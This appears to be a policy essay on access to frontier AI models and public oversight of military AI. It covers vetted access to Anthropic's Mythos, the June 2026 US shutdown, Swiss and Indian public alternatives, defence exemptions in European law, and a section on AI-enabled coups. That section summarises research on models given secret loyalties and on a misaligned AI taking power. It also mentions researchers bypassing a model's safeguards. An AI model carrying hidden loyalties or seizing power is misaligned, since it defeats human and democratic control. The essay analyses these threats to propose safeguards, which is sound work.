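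In most fields, the public loses little by using Fable instead of Mythos. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to the safeguards. The same comparison gives only Mythos's scores for hacking and protein design, so it doesn't show how much Fable's users lose there. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash in June from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 passed some questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. Anthropic later changed the biology safeguards, which it says substantially reduced false alarms.

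### How Anthropic chooses its defenders

Mythos began in April 2026 with a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for those that secure the most critical software. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company took less than three months to go from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. In October, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes, it opened vetted access to qualifying security professionals in three tiers. The rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

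- Defense Access covers investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. Organisations and individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each.
- Specialized Access covers high-risk tests of systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Only organisations can apply, for up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

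Individuals must show government identification, and organisations must prove that they are registered. By default, Anthropic keeps what Mythos users send and receive for 30 days to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. No tier permits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks or physical damage, so an army that wanted to cut the power to an enemy base would need a separate contract.

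The benefits to American agencies look large. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) reports that on 30 November verified public-sector security teams got Mythos 5.2 on an Amazon cloud that US citizens operate and that can handle data covered by arms-export rules. Some organisations in the earlier programme reported finding at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen reviewed eight systems in twelve days, which the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Both figures come from companies that sell such services, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Even so, few security agencies would want to go without such a tool while their opponents had one.

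Agencies elsewhere face a harder choice, because a European government that wanted Mythos to check the software behind its tax system would have to show an American company both the code and its weaknesses. Anthropic is preparing a form of monitoring that works on records in the customer's own storage. This would reduce the risk, but it was not yet generally available in November.

### Whether vetting is democratic

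Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of democratisation, and vetted access has a mixed record on them. It does most to democratise the use of AI. Many more people can use the model than if Anthropic had kept it secret, but far fewer can use its most dangerous abilities than if the company had published the weights.

Controlled access does little to democratise AI development, since approved users can build security tools with Mythos but cannot inspect or retrain it. It does almost nothing to share profits. The closest it comes is the $35 million in credits that Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers to organisations that help the maintainers of open-source software. The credits are useful support for maintainers, who often work unpaid, but Anthropic chose the amount and the recipients.

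Anthropic's access programme fails on governance because the company both writes the criteria and judges the applications, which is level L0 on the scale proposed by Ovadya and colleagues. The US government's role in Specialized Access is a partial exception, because its officials answer to an elected president, but they are accountable only to Americans. A Spanish company that wanted to test its own power grid under that tier would need a review involving a foreign government.

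The access rules exclude skilled people as well as suspicious ones. An independent researcher cannot get Red Team Access, whatever their record. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of past work. Nobody can apply from a free account. From 15 December, even Defense Access requires phishing-resistant logins. This is sensible, but a small hospital with one IT technician may struggle to comply. With separate approval, a firm can use Mythos on its customers' behalf, but it cannot yet sell them a product that lets them prompt the model themselves.

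A democracy might well choose similar restrictions, as many do for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. But legislators write the laboratory rules, and a rejected applicant can usually appeal to someone independent. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can reapply to Anthropic after seven days. A legislature could make the system much more democratic by setting the criteria in law and creating an appeals body, even if no more people got access.

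### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

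The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws. On 26 June officials restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June they lifted the order, a date the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert also records. In return, according to Sobhan, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI, meanwhile, limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

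Anthropic promised American security agencies early access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing and a significant amount of compute. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme under which developers offer certain models to the government up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Officials can use that time to warn hospitals and banks, but an intelligence agency could also use it to look for flaws in foreign networks before their owners have the model.

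Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. The phrase is fair, since the order took effect at once and foreign customers had no say. But the order covered only two models that had been on sale for three days, so customers could return to older ones. An order covering every American model after customers had used them for years would do far more harm.

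### Apertus, a public model

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, worked with the national supercomputing centre to build Apertus, a model that no foreign government can switch off. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English, and left out websites whose owners had opted out. It published the weights, training code and data preparation scripts, so outsiders can check almost every step. A public body could instead keep such a model on its own computers and offer hosted access.

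The team trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia chips. The larger version used up to 4,096 of them at a time, for about 6 million chip-hours and 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. That number of operations is nearly seven times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty on superintelligence, so such a treaty would stop universities as well as companies from building models like this.

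At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, the main training run for Apertus, the Swiss model, would cost $15 million. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure, almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, averages about $109 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic spends $15 million in a little over three hours. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's bill includes serving millions of requests and the Apertus figure leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but correcting for both would hardly close the gap.

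The gap affects quality. Ibrahim's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) reports more than four million downloads in the first year and some real uses, but also weaknesses on key tasks that limit the model's competitiveness. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one programmer may download it many times. The uses are modest and practical. In the Italian-speaking canton of Ticino, an adapted version does in-house translation, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *APERTVS.ai*. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Proton, a Swiss privacy company, has agreed to pass on feedback volunteered by users of its assistant. A newer version, 1.5, can also reason step by step and handle more than text.

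Anyone can download Apertus, so a security agency cannot withdraw it from a criminal. The team did not try to make the model resist determined misuse, because anyone with the weights can retrain it. They relied partly on filtering the training data instead. This approach is tolerable for a model that is less capable than others the public can already download. If Switzerland built a public model as capable as Mythos, it would have to decide whom to trust with it, as Anthropic did.

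### India's shared chips

India has concentrated on giving people access to chips. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.25 billion, over five years. The programme was first planned to provide 10,000 chips, but by early 2026 it offered more than 38,000, at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. Private cloud companies own the machines, and the government pays part of the users' bills. Start-ups, universities, students and public bodies can apply. One start-up, Sarvam AI, got 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months to build a model for Indian languages.

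Shared computing power widens development far more than vetted access does, because users can train their own models. They still can't match the leading companies, since Anthropic spends as much in about twelve days as the mission's whole budget for five years. But most researchers don't need to train a leading model. A university group that wanted 1,000 chip-hours would use the equivalent of all 38,000 chips for less than two minutes.

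Officials decide who gets the subsidy, so a ministry could deny computing power to a critic. Published criteria and independent reviewers would reduce that risk. The programme benefits security agencies because it trains engineers, keeps their work in the country, and identifies through its application process who is using large numbers of chips. But India, like Britain, still depends on American export policy for its best chips.

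### What governments agreed in New Delhi

India also made wider access the theme of the AI Impact Summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration. It introduced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for promoting access to basic resources such as compute and for supporting innovation that suits local needs. Other voluntary projects would share successful uses of AI between countries and collect tools and tests for making systems trustworthy.

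Getting both superpowers to endorse the same text was an achievement, since the United States had refused to sign at the previous summit, in Paris. They could agree partly because the text required so little. No government promised anyone a number of chips, a sum of money or continued service. When the United States cut off foreign users of Fable 5 four months later, those users could not point to any commitment it had broken.

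"Democratic diffusion" in the charter means diffusion among states, so a government could give all its new computing power to its police. A stronger agreement might reserve a fixed share of donated chips for universities and hospitals, and require suppliers to give notice before ending a service, except in an emergency.

### American and Chinese offers to other states

Both superpowers have their own programmes. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and the government can help with loans and diplomacy. The order's stated aim is to extend American leadership and "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The programme does not appear to be meant to reduce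 dependence on American technology. At New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios promoted the exports and rejected global governance of AI.

China presents its proposals as help for developing countries. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping them to build AI capacity. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and the government published an action plan that favoured shared infrastructure and open-source AI. A standing organisation could give poorer countries a seat that the American programme does not offer them. Their influence would depend on the voting rules and on who paid the staff.

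The United States has most of the chips and the strongest models, but it can cut off access to the models it hosts within a day, and the November 2026 chip rule adds conditions on some of the data centres that buy American hardware. China is short of chips, but countries can keep the Chinese models they have downloaded. A government that wants both capability and independence might reasonably run Chinese models on American chips, though security officials in both countries would dislike this.

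### Whether partial access is better than none

Critics of these programmes argue that recipients become dependent on a supplier that can withdraw service, raise prices or demand political favours. Supporters usually reply that limited access is still better than none. An example with invented numbers shows when each side is right.

Suppose a country gains 10 a year from renting a foreign model. It could instead use a weaker model of its own, worth 3 a year and costing 1 to maintain. If the supplier cuts the country off and it has no model in reserve, it gains nothing that year and suffers damage of 20, because hospitals and tax offices rely on the service. If *p* is the chance of a cut-off in any year, the three policies are worth:

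- Renting alone: 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*
- Renting with its own model in reserve: 10(1 − *p*) + 3*p* − 1 = 9 − 7*p*
- Using only its own model: 3 − 1 = 2

Renting alone is better than relying only on the country's own model as long as the chance of a cut-off is below about 27%, so the defenders of partial access are right in most ordinary circumstances. But keeping a reserve becomes worthwhile once that chance passes 1 in 23, or about 4%, and after June 2026 few governments could be confident that their risk was below that level. Renting with a reserve is never worse than relying only on the country's own model, however likely a cut-off is.

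The calculation assumes that a country can keep its reserve model in working order while everyone uses a better one. This is difficult because engineers prefer the stronger model and finance ministers resent paying for a spare. The calculation also leaves out threats. A supplier that never cuts anyone off can still gain a UN vote or a military base by hinting that it might, and the more damage a cut-off would do, the more it can demand. A government has a much better reason to refuse if its hospital system can switch to Apertus within a day and has practised doing so.

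## Public control over military and intelligence uses

A country with a secure supply of AI still has to decide what its soldiers and spies may do with it. It could let them keep using the models, within limits the public sets through parliament, the courts and independent inspectors. That would democratise the governance of military AI without demilitarising the technology, and a country could do it alone, without having to check what its rivals were doing. The main obstacle is secrecy. Voters cannot judge a targeting system they have never heard of, but publishing its details could help an enemy evade it.

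### What secrecy removes

Each form of public control loses something to secrecy, and each has a partial substitute.

| Form of control | What secrecy removes | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Knowledge of the uses that need a rule | Briefings for a committee with security clearance |
| Budget | The cost and purpose of secret programmes | A classified annex for the committee, with published totals |
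| Procurement rules | Contract terms and test results | Public standards for every supplier, and auditors who can read the contracts |
| Weapons review | The lawyers' reasoning and conditions | Cleared reviewers from outside the armed forces, and a published summary |
| Inspectors | Public access to sites and records | Full access for the inspectors, who publish an edited report |
| Courts | Evidence, and often the victim's knowledge that AI played a part | Closed hearings with cleared lawyers |
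| Publication | Details of current systems | Disclosure after a fixed delay |

American rules on autonomous weapons show what a security-cleared committee can add. The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review such weapons before development and again before use. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center study (Toh and Ayoub 2026), reports that in 2019 the department disclosed that no weapon had ever been required to undergo this review. In 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true. Officials can also waive the review for an "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. Since 2025 Congress has required the department to report each waiver to the defence committees, describing the weapon and giving the reasons. Committee members can now object to a waiver, though most voters will never know what the objection was about.

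Budgets give legislators more power but less precision. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, a figure that includes a lot of hardware and leaves out AI in other programmes. Intelligence units can keep their AI spending secret. A committee can stop a new drone by refusing to fund it, but it cannot easily stop an army from using a general-purpose model for targeting, because the licence may cost the same whether staff use it to rank targets or answer emails.

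Procurement is a better place to set detailed conditions. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out that a contract determines what the supplier must prove and who answers for failures. They want governments to publish their expectations, including acceptable error rates and testing methods. A government could do this even if it kept the contracts secret. Goussac and Boulanin also want governments to keep enough expertise to test suppliers' claims independently. In 2022 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit found that contractors often left basic details about their algorithms out of its ethics worksheets, and that it depended on them to "self-monitor".

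Independent testing matters because the results can be embarrassing. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% in snow, compared with 84% for soldiers. Maven has presumably improved since, but outsiders need current figures to know by how much. The Pentagon's testing office publishes a yearly unclassified report, a useful form of delayed disclosure. Hegseth has halved the office's staff, although it oversees 268 weapons systems.

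Inspectors can expose a bad project without giving away military secrets. In 2021 the US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. A year later, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing them. At a hearing in 2023, a congressman revealed that most soldiers who tried the headset had suffered at least one physical impairment. This oversight came after the Army had spent about $1.5 billion, but before any soldier had to wear the headset in combat.

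American courts almost never examine the conduct of war. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls AI inside a secret agency a "double black box", because outsiders cannot see the agency's decisions and the agency may not understand the model's decisions. Toh and Ayoub add a third box, the supplier's trade secrets, which public-records law also protects from disclosure.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing at least 157 people, most of them children. According to *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026), by the British campaign group Drone Wars, the building had once belonged to a naval facility next door, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years.

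Drone Wars summarises a Bloomberg investigation that relied partly on anonymous officials. Staff had to reassess more than a thousand possible targets in days, when similar work had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Some expected Maven, a system made by Palantir, to warn them about out-of-date intelligence. People familiar with the contracts said the government was mainly responsible for data quality. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies.

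Accounts of the software's part in the strike differ. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, write that an algorithm reportedly identified the target and that human oversight failed to catch the error. The officials in Bloomberg's account put more emphasis on an old list of targets and on staff who trusted the system too much. The remedy would depend on the fault, since an algorithm that picks the wrong buildings needs retraining or removal, while an old list needs someone with the time to check it.

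The Pentagon announced an investigation in March but had published no report more than six months later. A law could require such a report within a fixed period and let a security-cleared independent body remove details that would help an enemy. The Iranian families have little chance of success in an American court, and Toh and Ayoub describe compensation for civilian victims of US military action as ad hoc.

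### The defence exemptions in European law

Europe has written more law on AI than the United States, but has left armed forces out of most of it. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of organisation, including private contractors.

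The word "exclusively" keeps dual-use products partly under the Act. A company that sells one model to hospitals and armies must still meet the Act's requirements, but the Act does not govern what the army does with the model. The Act would also apply if a police force borrowed a military surveillance system to watch a demonstration. An agency that tracks terrorist suspects may be serving both national security, which is exempt, and public security, which is not. Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, warns that the two are difficult to separate.

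Recital 24 of the EU AI Act justifies the exemption for military and national security uses on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law governs military activity. This fairly describes the division of powers in the EU, but international law provides no regulator that can demand an army's test results.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention treats national security and defence differently (Council of Europe, 2024). Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required" to apply it to AI activities that protect the state's national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, human rights obligations and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes matters "relating to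 national defence" with no such condition. The European Commission (2025) attributes the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's founding statute, which places defence outside the organisation's remit.

A court or a parliament could hold a government to the condition in the security clause, so Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) goes a little too far in calling the clause a "blanket exemption". But the condition mostly restates duties that governments already have. An intelligence agency that used AI to read citizens' messages would still have to obey human rights law, but not the convention's own requirements on transparency and oversight.

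### How Britain oversees military AI

Neither the EU's AI Act, which doesn't bind Britain now that it has left the EU, nor the Council of Europe convention, which Britain has signed, restricts the British armed forces' use of AI. Control therefore depends on domestic institutions, at a time when military AI is expanding rapidly. Cole and Wilkinson report that the government plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, agreed in August to train British military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson support the ambition but want mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces introduce the technology.

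The UK government has sped up purchasing by relaxing some controls. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) describes a route for software and AI that takes three months, compared with a previous average of 6.5 years. A new Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce has £100 million, according to the government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. The government's announcement, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, gives the taskforce "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls" and promises strict policies and meaningful oversight, but it is specific only about the exemptions.

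Parliament can question purchases, though often only after ministers have made them. In December 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave Palantir a contract without a competition. Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026) records that Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, who chairs the Commons Defence Committee, asked in February why it had done so. The minister replied that the government had published the agreement in a transparency note, according to Westminster Brief's *Ministry of Defence*. UK Defence Journal's *UK says military data remains sovereign under Palantir deal* quotes an assurance that nobody can change the arrangements for British data without the ministry's consent. These answers cover disclosure and data, but not how often the software is wrong.

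Most of the safeguards are inside the ministry. According to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), the ministry's internal directive on AI, JSP 936, requires systems from outside suppliers to meet the same standards as its own. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records a minister saying that serving military lawyers carry out the legal reviews of new weapons required by the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions. These lawyers may do the reviews very well, but they are not independent of the organisation seeking the weapons.

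The ministry has also had an AI Ethics Advisory Panel since 2021, with members from universities, industry and civil society. It publishes minutes, such as the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025). The panel can advise and criticise but, according to the ministry, has no authority to make decisions. It would be at L1 at most on the Democracy Levels scale, and its members are unelected experts. The government says its new AI Expert Advisory Group builds on the panel, while Drone Wars says the group has replaced it.

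Disclosure also fails where nobody keeps records. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that a freedom of information request revealed that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Even an inspector with full security clearance could not work out whether AI had reduced civilian deaths if nobody had counted them. Overton's earlier analysis, *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), also raises concerns about secrecy and reliance on contractors.

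Some secrecy is reasonable. Drone Wars has published a list of 26 British military AI programmes, and the Ministry of Defence refused to describe three, all for the Royal Air Force. But Richard Barrons, a retired general, told the Defence Committee in public that the planned digital targeting web would help with "ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems". If that can be said in public, the ministry can probably disclose which programmes have passed an independent test.

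British intelligence agencies face stronger outside checks than the armed forces. A judge must approve a minister's warrant before an agency can intercept communications, a cleared committee of MPs and peers can examine its work, and a tribunal hears complaints partly in secret. None of these bodies has a comparable role in military targeting. Britain could create a judge-led commissioner for military AI, with full access to test results and strike records and a duty to publish a yearly report. The commissioner would examine strikes after they took place, so the reviews would not delay them.

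The need for public control is greater because Britain's main limits are policies rather than laws. A government that opposes weapons without meaningful human involvement can reverse that position without Parliament's approval. Drone Wars cites a *Financial Times* headline from the summer reporting that the military was considering lethal strikes without human approval.

### The bills before Congress

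The US Congress is considering several proposals on military AI, most of them connected to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association reported in July that a Senate committee had approved a set of rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). One provision, from Senator Mark Kelly, is meant to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). Wilbanks and Chappell welcome the Senate's work but find important gaps in the protection of civilians (*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, 2026).

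Authority alone is a weak requirement if officers have no time to check the targets. Toh and Ayoub want the rules to set a minimum level of human oversight between identifying a target and firing. They also support Senator Peter Welch's AWARE Act, which would make the Pentagon submit yearly risk assessments of its AI weapons, and the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop government agencies from buying personal data that the law otherwise protects. The second bill would directly address part of Anthropic's concern about surveillance.

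None of these proposals was law in October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for robust limits in the final defence bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported little agreement among legislators and continued opposition to regulation from President Trump. A provision in the defence bill is more likely to become law than a separate bill, because Congress passes the defence bill every year, but negotiators from the two chambers can quietly remove the provision.

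### Whether companies or governments should set the limits

While Congress debates, the Pentagon and its suppliers are setting the limits on military and intelligence uses of AI themselves. The Pentagon's supporters argue that voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and that a firm should not gain control over defence policy just because it makes the best software. A company that can refuse to help the government spy on Americans could also refuse to help it defend an ally that the company's owner dislikes.

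This is a convincing argument against letting a supplier approve or block individual operations. It is less convincing as a defence of the "all lawful purposes" standard, because it treats the executive as the whole elected government. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons without a vote in Congress. Agencies buy personal data under laws that Congress passed before AI made the data so revealing, and Congress has not really authorised practices it never considered.

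Defenders of Anthropic's position argue that a supplier may decline legal work it considers wrong. American doctors' associations tell their members not to take part in executions, and few people think this takes control of criminal justice away from elected governments. A refusal also leaves the government free to find another supplier or to change the law.

But company limits also have weaknesses. Executives can drop them when the market changes, as Google did, and may be wrong about the facts behind them. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, by the British trade association techUK, observes that Anthropic and the Pentagon had "no shared basis" for settling whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. An independent laboratory with security clearance could at least have tested Claude.

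The best division of responsibility depends on what the legislature has decided. If Parliament debates autonomous air defence and votes to allow it, a company that disagrees should be able to turn down the contract, but not to accept it and then block the missiles. If officials instead rely on a secret legal opinion to start a new kind of surveillance, a supplier's public refusal may be the only way voters find out. Companies should therefore be free to refuse openly and in advance, while laws set the minimum limits for every supplier. The law also has to protect companies from punishment for refusing, or they will have little real freedom to do so.

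### When soldiers no longer have to agree

Public control also depends on people inside the state who can refuse an illegal order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. Even dictators now need soldiers to use force and officials to run the government. If AI systems could do that work, a small group could seize or keep power without persuading anyone else. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that one could happen in an established democracy.

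They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to him alone. Someone at a developer could give models a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden as the government and army adopted them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that was better than any human expert at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

History partly supports the argument. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building. But Chinese troops fired on protesters in Beijing in 1989, so soldiers' refusal has never been a reliable protection.

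Replacing human military units with AI could make a coup more likely to succeed. Suppose a coup needs ten units, and each has an independent 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If copies of one AI model control all ten, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance of success is about 80%. Using models from five independent suppliers would cut it to about 33%. Training a single model to refuse 99% of the time would cut it to 1%, if the training worked. Human units also influence one another, so the real difference between human and AI units is smaller.

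Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- Developers should train models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and put the same rule into government contracts.
- Independent teams should check models, training data and code for secret loyalties, with security strong enough to stop senior executives from tampering.
- Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to seize power.
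- Developers should share information about their models' abilities with several independent bodies, including the legislature.

Building models to refuse illegal orders conflicts with what the Pentagon wants. Such a model has to distinguish illegal orders from lawful ones, and it could wrongly refuse a lawful one during a battle. The D.C. Circuit has already counted such refusals against Anthropic. A government could reduce the problem by applying this safeguard mainly to operations against its own citizens and institutions, though a model's inputs may not show whom it is being used against. Buying from several suppliers, another safeguard, is easier to reconcile with security because it also protects the army if one model fails.

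Another objection is that the scenario requires AI far more capable than any now in military service. That makes the threat less urgent, but rules about loyalty would be much harder to introduce after an army had automated its command. The plotters might also lose control of their AI. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *AI-enabled coups*, argues that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can no longer easily use other people to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then take power. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes an attempted coup more dangerous for everyone else.

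### What an opinion poll can authorise

Governments and campaigners both claim public support for their positions on military AI. Toh and Ayoub write that many Americans seriously doubt that AI will be developed and used responsibly. Drone Wars says the British public expects its forces to obey the laws of war, but gives no figures. Neither statement is precise enough to settle policy. Someone who distrusts AI in general, for example, may still want the military to use it to shoot down missiles.

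The best-known international poll is more specific but dates from late 2020, when Ipsos surveyed about 19,000 people online in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Ipsos defined autonomous weapons, mentioned that the United Nations was reviewing their strategic, legal and moral implications, and asked how people felt about the use of such weapons in war. About three in five were opposed and one in five were in favour. The invasion of Ukraine and the arrival of ChatGPT may have changed opinions since then.

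Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. In survey experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz, who also worked on the West Point study, found that Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons when they read that other countries were developing them or that the weapons would protect US troops. A campaign group and a defence ministry could therefore each commission an honest poll and get opposite majorities.

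A well-designed poll can show that a policy lacks public support, which can give legislators a good reason to hold a vote. But a poll cannot make an unlawful strike lawful, and its respondents cannot give informed consent to a system whose error rate is secret. Polls also leave out the people most at risk, since pollsters in Washington or London do not survey the towns that American or British forces may bomb.
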